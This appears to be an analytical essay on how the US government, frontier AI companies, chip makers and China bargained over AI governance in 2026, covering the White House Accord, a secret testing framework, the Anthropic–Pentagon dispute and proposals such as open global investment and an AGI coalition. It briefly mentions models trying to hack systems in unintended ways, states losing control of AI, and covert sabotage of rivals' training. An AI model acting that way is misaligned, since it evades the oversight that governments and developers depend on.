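By August, the administration was considering going beyond a pledge and creating an independent body to test advanced models for security risks before release, according to *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an account of Politico's reporting in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The body would be modeled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under federal supervision. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and senior officials supported the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in a mid-August phone call that he opposed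 it. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, proposed a looser voluntary association like the Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, supported that approach.

### How the Accord came to be written

In late September, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Accord originated in their conversation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026) adds that the two men discussed concerns about AI regulation.

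Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia at the time, about principles the industry could offer Trump at their next meeting. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over. Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The account rests on unnamed sources, though two newsrooms reached it separately.

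Zuckerberg objected to a regulator in August and drafted a voluntary alternative in September. Nobody has shown that he drafted it to head off a regulator. Still, a company that could face a regulator if no agreement is reached has a reason to offer something milder while the regulator is still only a proposal.

The public had almost no time to object. The day before the signing, when Deccan Chronicle published *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026), the White House had not confirmed that a meeting would take place. The executives had lunch with Trump in the East Room on 29 September, and he posted the signed text on his social network late that day.

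Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. Those who attended without signing included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* reports that the heads of Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks also attended.

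The text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, so AMD and Palantir unsurprisingly did not sign. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to explain, since both train their own models and own huge data centers that other developers depend on.

### What the six companies promised

The Accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

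1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
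4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

Mascellino points out that the clause about hacking most clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The text leaves open whether legislators should later turn the steps "into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to them either way.

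The Accord is thin as a set of founding terms. It deals mainly with inspection, and the inspectors answer to the company they inspect. It does not require anyone to publish what an auditor finds, and it provides for no common auditor or agreed method of testing, gaps that Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes. It has no penalties, and it had no deadlines when it was signed. It does not cover pace, liability or the division of gains. At the lunch, Trump said that communities hosting data centers should benefit financially, but the Accord does not include this.

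The standard for control is that a model should behave "as intended", without specifying whose intentions count. A model that did exactly what its developer wanted would meet this standard even if most people would reject the purpose.

The external audit is the most useful of the four layers, because developers do much of their own safety testing. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so a paid audit isn't necessarily worthless. But financial auditors follow common accounting standards, a regulator inspects them, and investors eventually see the company's books. The Accord has no equivalent to any of these safeguards.

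### Is the Accord a pact?

O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition has several parts, and the Accord fits some of them much better than others.

The agreement is explicit, and its parties are a select group. Trump published the text within hours, unlike the negotiators of Spain's "restaurant agreements", but the drafting was just as private.

Whether it sets "rules governing the exercise of power" is more doubtful. It governs how each company supervises itself, but does not settle who may build frontier models, who may use them and for what, or who could order a company to stop.

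The weakest fit is with the guarantees of "vital interests". No signatory promises a rival anything, and the government promises nothing in writing. But an unwritten exchange is easy to see. The companies want to keep building without new legal limits, and the president wanted to respond to a frightening summer without regulation. Trump said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

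The parties immediately disagreed about what they had exchanged. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote as if the companies had settled the matter by "accepting responsibility". Amodei's view implies that the companies have accepted that laws may follow, whereas Sacks's implies that the Accord lets them avoid such laws. The Accord contains no real guarantee that would settle the question.

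Pacts usually also forbid the parties from appealing to outsiders. The Accord does not, and Amodei and Zuckerberg were talking to reporters the same day. Like a pact, though, it commits the companies to settle further questions among themselves at regular meetings.

The signatories were also business rivals who had disagreed about regulation, rather than the opponents that a pact usually brings together. Nobody in the room represented the people who wanted binding rules. The Accord was closer to an industry position that the president countersigned than to a pact.

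The Accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and developers have loosened voluntary pledges before.

### What happened after the signing

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the force will consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, and report within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An intelligence chief is an odd choice if the aim is to let the public see how the companies are doing.

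Members of the force met all six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

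So the Accord did not vanish, as some voluntary pledges do, and its deadlines make it possible to tell if a company has missed one. But on 4 December none of the deadlines had arrived, and the statement set none for publishing auditors' findings. The companies also agreed on the deadlines with the same officials who had praised self-policing.

One of the six signatories, Huang, had already left his post by 20 November, when a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, called him Nvidia's former chief executive. Nvidia still sent representatives to the December meeting, so the commitment has at least survived one change of leader.

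### The testing rules that the public cannot read

The federal testing framework preceded the Accord by eight weeks and is, if anything, more like a pact. Trump ordered it in June, and officials spent about two months writing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it. The administration said it would not publish the framework.

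Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters. A developer may give the government a near-final model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies then review it. The framework covers "closed" models, whose developers don't share the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind the decision may be classified. The public also does not know who is on the list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models.

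During the review, the submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it. This restriction could matter a great deal because companies often use new models internally for months before selling them, and earlier proposals for regulation largely overlooked that period. If it works as reported, the government would have a little influence over internal use, but a developer that disliked the restriction could decline to submit the model.

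The framework involves a select set of actors and lacks a public explanation, as O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition would lead us to expect. It also comes closer than the Accord to allocating power, because someone decides which models to examine and who sees them early. Each side protects its interests, with the government seeing dangerous models before its adversaries do and the companies keeping the final decision to release.

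Smaller developers were absent from most of these negotiations. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some developers expect this to help them, because they will face fewer obstacles than the market leaders. Others fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval. Both could be true, for different customers. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

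The critics came from different political camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies can read does not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared the opposite danger, a licensing system run "behind closed doors". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House and co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could question it. They disagree about how much regulation there should be, and because the rulebook is secret, the public cannot tell which of them is right about it.

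### The agreement with China

The US and Chinese governments are closer to the classic parties to a pact than six companies and a friendly president are, because each can damage the other and neither can impose terms. So far, though, they have agreed on very little.

After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, so the comparison is generous. A government that discovers its own agents inside the other country's networks has good reasons not to disclose it,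 and nothing announced in September requires it to.

The dialogue may have started on time. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) links to an 11 November article. According to its headline, the Treasury secretary announced that the two countries were launching the dialogue. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is weak evidence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

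Bessent himself gave different versions of the rule. The quoted sentence covers any military decision, but in the same interview he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and then that no major operation should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might comply with the other two. "Involved" is vague, because it could mean choosing the target or pressing a button when a machine recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make.

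The Chinese account was even more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal to cooperate, with no mention of the military. More than a week after the summit, neither government had said how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

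Two years earlier, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not a treaty either, but it left a stronger record because the White House included it in its written summary of the meeting, which each side could cite to the other.

As a pact, the arrangement with China has the right parties but almost no terms, and it doesn't guarantee anyone's vital interests. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that the competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, but a promise about wartime conduct is hard to believe when no one can check it.

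### Who was not there

Congress as a body took no part in the August framework or the Accord, though a dinner conversation with Speaker Johnson may have started the Accord. On the day of the signing, Trump asked Congress to write the term "super intelligence" into law.

American states had the most to lose from being absent from the negotiations, because many of their legislatures had been writing AI rules. Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance* reports that Huang told a small group in the Oval Office in late 2025 that Trump had to act against a patchwork of state laws. Shortly afterwards, Trump signed an executive order against states that enacted AI rules. The account comes from people familiar with the matter, and other executives had been making the same complaint, so Huang's appeal may not have prompted the order.

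Personal access seems to have mattered a lot. Al Bayan describes direct conversations between Trump and technology executives as an informal but crucial part of policymaking that sometimes delays or changes an initiative at the last minute. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* describes how Meta's Dina Powell McCormick spent a year lobbying officials across Washington. The Democrats who won the November midterms have since taken an interest in her lobbying.

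No union is among the reported participants in any of the three agreements, or on the law firm's list of groups that the Super Intelligence Force will consult. The developers' employees did not take part in the negotiations either, though more than 1,200 of them had signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on ways to slow AI research, according to The Decoder.

Most of the world's governments had no say in the American terms or the talks with China. Their own forum is the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, when 28 signatories agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. MeriTalk notes that the declaration from the New Delhi summit put more stress on voluntary measures led by industry. That shift brought the summits close to the Trump administration's position.

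The force's promised consultation comes after the six companies agreed on the text. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi's study of constitutions found that participation mattered less at this late stage. Consumer groups can now comment on how the four layers of self-inspection should work, but they will find it harder to add a new subject.

### When developers have asked the public

Some developers had asked the public about AI rules well before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The participants were a rough cross-section by age, gender, income and region. They could vote on proposed rules or add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The company described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023).

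Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of written principles used to train a model. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. This counters the common objection that public input would make models worse, at least for small models and these tests.

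OpenAI's 2023 program, *Democratic Inputs to AI*, gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. One recipient, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer on divisive subjects, such as a request for advice about abortion. The institute's *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) reports that 89 percent thought the outcome fair, even if the group had not ranked their own value as the wisest. This is an encouraging sign that people who disagree can settle on rules, but it doesn't show whether a company would follow them. OpenAI had said at the outset that the experiments were not intended to be binding, at least for the time being.

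In 2025, the US government invited comments on a national AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. In July, just before the White House published the plan, a coalition of labor, consumer, civil rights and environmental groups released a rival People's AI Action Plan. The coalition argued that technology and oil lobbyists should not write the rules for AI at the expense of workers and families, and demanded a plan that put the public's well-being first.

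| Exercise | The question | Who took part | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 American adults | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and later added one principle, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's grants | How could a public choose rules for AI? | Ten funded teams and their volunteers | OpenAI set up a team to develop the ideas, but the results did not bind it |
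| White House request for comments | What should a national AI plan contain? | More than 10,000 commenters | Officials wrote the plan and could use or ignore them |
| People's AI Action Plan | None; the groups set their own agenda | More than 80 organizations | The government had no duty to respond |

None of the four bound anyone with the power to act. The developers' exercises were also narrow. Anthropic asked what a chatbot should do, so participants who thought the company should build more slowly or share its profits had no useful way to vote for that. Lazar and Pascal distinguish between input and control, and these participants had only input.

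A random sample of 1,000 people should not be able to bind anyone on national policy, because nobody elected them. A better design might still have let them bind the company on a limited matter, such as how its chatbot handles political arguments. Anthropic could have promised to adopt any rule that, say, 70 percent of participants supported, or to publish its reasons for refusing.

The People's AI Action Plan had self-selected signatories, who, unlike Anthropic's participants, are not a cross-section of the public. But they were free to raise wages, energy costs and corporate power because no company had written the questions. A union that signed the plan also still has its members and can press its demands again, whereas Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each on average and then dispersed.

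## What do developers, compute holders and governments need from one another?

Unlike the participants in Anthropic's survey, the companies and officials who wrote the agreements of 2026 could stop the work. Training a frontier model takes a developer's staff, a compute holder's machines and a government's permission, and each of the three can withhold its part. Wood found that the wars in South Africa and El Salvador could end in bargains because each side needed the other. Developers, compute holders and governments need one another in much the same way, so they are likely to do most of the bargaining over the founding terms.

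| Group | What it supplies | What it could do without the others | What it would struggle to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Trained models, and staff who can make better ones | Very little, beyond research on paper | Chips and electricity |
| Compute holders | Chips, data centers and power | Use their machines for other work, or train models of their own | Customers who need so many chips, and permission to build and export |
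| Governments | Permits, contracts, export licenses and force | Tax, forbid or seize, and use the models they already hold | People who can build the next model |

Some developers are also compute holders. Google and Meta train frontier models in their own data centers, while OpenAI grew using computing power that Microsoft supplied under contract. Even developers with their own data centers need chips, which most of them buy from Nvidia.

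A threat to withhold something works best when the other side needs a steady supply of it. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to rented computers within minutes. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, neither Nvidia nor the government that licensed the sale can easily get it back. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can also cut customers off, but it can't easily take back a copy it has handed over.

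### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose account rests mostly on undisputed facts, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

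On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

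The threats to compel Anthropic and to blacklist it are inconsistent, because the government has no reason to compel a company that it could easily replace or that it believes to be dangerous. But both make sense as bargaining moves. "Many other vendors" was a claim about the Pentagon's alternatives to a deal, and the blacklist would have damaged Anthropic's alternatives. The threat to compel Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon's alternatives were worse than Hegseth claimed.

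Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Amodei (2026) recalled in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that news of a Pentagon deal with OpenAI came the same day. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic promised to sue and told customers that the law could affect only their Pentagon work.

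Despite the threats, Anthropic did not make the last two concessions. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his negotiator emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

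Anthropic could hold out because it did not depend on the Pentagon. It told an appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, so investors evidently thought it could manage without the Pentagon.

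The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If Anthropic withdrew, the military would lose only later models. A developer's leverage over a customer with its own copy therefore depends on how fast models improve, and if progress stalls, the developer has little left to withhold.

Judges disagreed about whether the government may exclude a supplier in this way. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a developer manipulates its product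 when it trains restrictions into a model, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes.

If the ruling stands, a developer has two weak ways to limit a military customer. It can put the limit in a contract, but it may be unable to check whether the customer complies. Or it can train the limit into the model, which gives the government grounds to exclude it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

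Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing, covered in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise to build safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a blacklisting. Thayer's point is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify telling military contractors to drop Anthropic for work unrelated to the military.

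### The Fable 5 order

In June, Anthropic complied with a different government demand on the day it arrived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Citing national security, the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer.

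CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. They were still off ten days later. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards but had misunderstood the problem. Most of the public detail comes from the company, and the government's letter did not explain the concern.

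The government got the developer to comply fully without bargaining. As a customer in February, it could only take its business elsewhere and try to scare off other customers, but in June it could make continued service illegal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the June action an escalation in the use of export controls.

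The order also hurt American customers, which probably limits how often a government can do this. Even so, every later negotiation took place under the threat of another order. Developers that agreed in August to let officials test their models knew what the government could do without an agreement, though nobody has shown that this was why they agreed.

### Chip licenses and Nvidia's board

Nvidia and the US government influenced each other. Nvidia needs a license to sell advanced chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the administration for months. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Records later released by a House committee chair showed that nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved for Chinese buyers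 by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

Here a compute holder influenced a government, apparently through persuasion and personal access, since Lau and colleagues mention no threat. The licenses were also supposed to matter to China, but Washington can use them as leverage only if Chinese developers come to depend on the chips, and those developers would keep any chips already delivered. Selling more chips therefore makes a later cutoff hurt Chinese developers more, but also leaves them better prepared for it.

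The White House influenced Nvidia in turn. Huang resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Five days later, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and the board had done so by 23 November.

Lau and colleagues report no explicit threat in this case either, and the directors had their own reason to reconsider, because Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left. Still, Nvidia needs export licenses, so its directors would have known what the administration could do without being told. Huang was also back before Nvidia's representatives attended the December meeting on the White House Accord, so that meeting did not test whether a successor would honor his signature.

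In each of these cases, the government was made up of several bodies that wanted different things, so a company that fails to persuade one office can try another. The National Security Agency, which reportedly used Mythos, is part of the department that was removing Claude. While the White House was allowing chip sales, members of both parties in Congress were trying to add tighter export limits to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

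### Several rival developers, or one leader

In early 2026, several developers were close enough in quality for Hegseth's "many other vendors" to be believable. The bargaining arithmetic used earlier shows how such competition reduces a developer's share. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to the Pentagon and a developer together, and the developer would make 10 without it. If a rival's model would give the Pentagon 60, the developer's share is $(100 + 10 - 60)/2$, or 25. If the developer is far ahead and the next-best model would give the Pentagon only 20, its share rises to 45.

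But a government also has more reason to seize a clear leader. Suppose it could take over the company, lose some of the staff and still get 80 from it. The leader's share would fall to 15, less than it would have got with strong rivals. A big lead helps a developer only while a takeover is illegal or its government would lose too much from one.

The number of rivals also determines who has to take part in the negotiations. If there are several developers, a deal on pace must include all of them or be backed by a government that can bind the rest. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that when one company gives up a harmful but profitable product, a competitor may supply it instead. If one developer leads, it could settle most of the terms with its host government and chip suppliers.

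Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to make a takeover unattractive. One or more ordinary companies build AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including rival governments, can buy shares. He suggests that any one country might be limited to something like 20 percent. The host government can block unsafe products, but it promises not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell. If there is only one company, the host may also help it stay ahead, for example by restricting competitors' access to chips. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

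Under this model, boards and large shareholders would bargain with the host government. Other states could vote their shares, regulate AI products in their own markets or, as a last resort, seize data centers on their territory. Citizens could buy shares too, though Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence.

Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of humanity, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be $1 - 0.042$, or about 0.96. He estimates that world stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further.

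That comparison works better for money than for power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, each with a thousand votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like votes to be widely distributed, but selling shares to the public does not ensure that.

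The model also depends on the host government keeping its promise not to take control, which is a commitment problem. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders would defend their property, and he would add legal obstacles and foreign data centers. But having shareholders around the world did not keep the president from intervening in the choice of Nvidia's chief executive. A government that threatened a developer with the Defense Production Act in February would also have trouble convincing foreign investors that it would never use the act.

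### A government takeover or a joint project

If a government took over the leading developer, the company's executives would no longer negotiate as an independent party. The government would still need the staff, who could quit, and chips, which depend on foreign suppliers. It would negotiate mainly with other governments, each wanting a share of control or at least protection from the project.

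Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, considers the most extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. Whoever governs that project decides whose instructions the system will follow. If AGI quickly leads to far more capable systems, the project could pull so far ahead that nobody could check it. Whether this happens depends on how fast and how long progress continues, and on how little the project needs outsiders. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and step in. Forethought would therefore rather have governments lead from the start than take over in haste.

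It recommends a coalition of democracies with several governments in control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Each country's voting power would be weighted and fixed, because a state might otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

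Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a global democracy and thinks a coalition would achieve most of the benefit anyway. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million people with representation multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from a few hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only a few tens. Counting this way makes excluding more than seven billion people look like a fairly small loss, and few of them would be likely to accept that.

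The coalition's rules would also be interim, and members would be bound to renegotiate them after a set number of years. The precedent is Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, whose members started under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Forethought argues that people would design better permanent institutions after more thought and with AGI's help.

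The precedent may not hold for an AGI project. A satellite network needs ground stations at both ends of every call, so the United States still needed foreign partners in 1973. An AGI project might need its partners much less after a few years than it did at the start. If so, the country hosting the machines would have the least reason to reopen the terms when the deadline came.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

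In a two-state deal, each government would make promises about companies and then have to control them. Developers and compute holders would matter mainly because the governments would need them to carry out the deal. An American president would also have to expect lawsuits from companies that objected, as Anthropic's suits show.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the two states can already restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees its rival nearing a decisive lead in AI has reason to be afraid, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The threatened state would try to sabotage the project. It might start by spying and secretly degrading the training, then openly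 attack power and cooling systems, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Since large data centers are hard to protect, they expect neither state to risk trying for a monopoly.

On this view, the threat of sabotage also gives each state leverage to demand inspections. A government that lets inspectors in can show that a data center runs only ordinary services, so its rival has no reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets. They reject a voluntary halt because nobody could verify it, and a national crash program because China would act before it succeeded.

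Hendrycks and colleagues assume that each state can recognize a dangerous project in time. But a better training method might give a developer a large lead without any new construction that satellites could detect. They point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide sabotage. That also makes deterrence harder to maintain, because a state that cannot tell sabotage from a software bug may miss a real warning or retaliate for an attack that never happened. They describe the standoff as the default, but they support this mainly by analogy with nuclear weapons and by arguing that sabotage would be easy.

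### How many parties should there be?

Small groups can act quickly. They can also keep secrets more easily, since every additional party with access to a model's files is another possible leak. Bostrom thinks a fully inclusive international project would take a long time to negotiate, which is a serious problem if AGI is only a few years away. He also thinks the states and investors who now have power would have little reason to support it.

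Verification is also simpler with fewer parties. If every party inspects every other, two parties need 2 sets of inspections, five need 20 and ten need 90. But parties can avoid most of this growth by sharing an inspectorate, as most states do for nuclear material through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Secrecy also protects the negotiators from their own public. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An agreement made in secret would have a weak claim to legitimacy, so people who disliked its terms might not accept it as rightful. A new majority in Congress, for instance, would have little reason to protect an arrangement that Congress had no part in making.

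Forethought expects that rival countries might steal model files, neglect safety to catch up, or launch military strikes if they faced a possible world government that excluded them. Forethought would offer these countries benefits and assurances, but would give authoritarian ones few formal votes. Assurances are hard to believe from a project that will soon be much stronger than everyone else, even if its intentions are good. Bostrom's idea of putting data centers in other countries is more promising because those countries could seize them if the other parties broke their word. He also mentions a remote switch that would disable critical hardware if enough of the parties agreed to use it.

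The number of outsiders who could wreck a deal depends mostly on chips. As long as frontier training requires huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, two states could keep most others out by controlling sales. The chip companies would then be enforcing the agreement, whether or not they had helped negotiate it. If training comes to need much less computing power, more countries and companies could break the deal, and its founders would have to bargain with them too.

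## Would advanced AI take away the leverage that publics have had?

Publics took no direct part in most of the bargaining described so far, yet governments have seldom been able to ignore them for long. One explanation is that governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, and staff offices and armies, and they lose some of that labor and revenue if they treat citizens badly enough. If AI systems could do the same jobs, governments would lose much less by mistreating citizens.

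*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotting or going on strike. The other is that institutions depend on human labor and judgment, so an institution that neglects human needs eventually stops functioning. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

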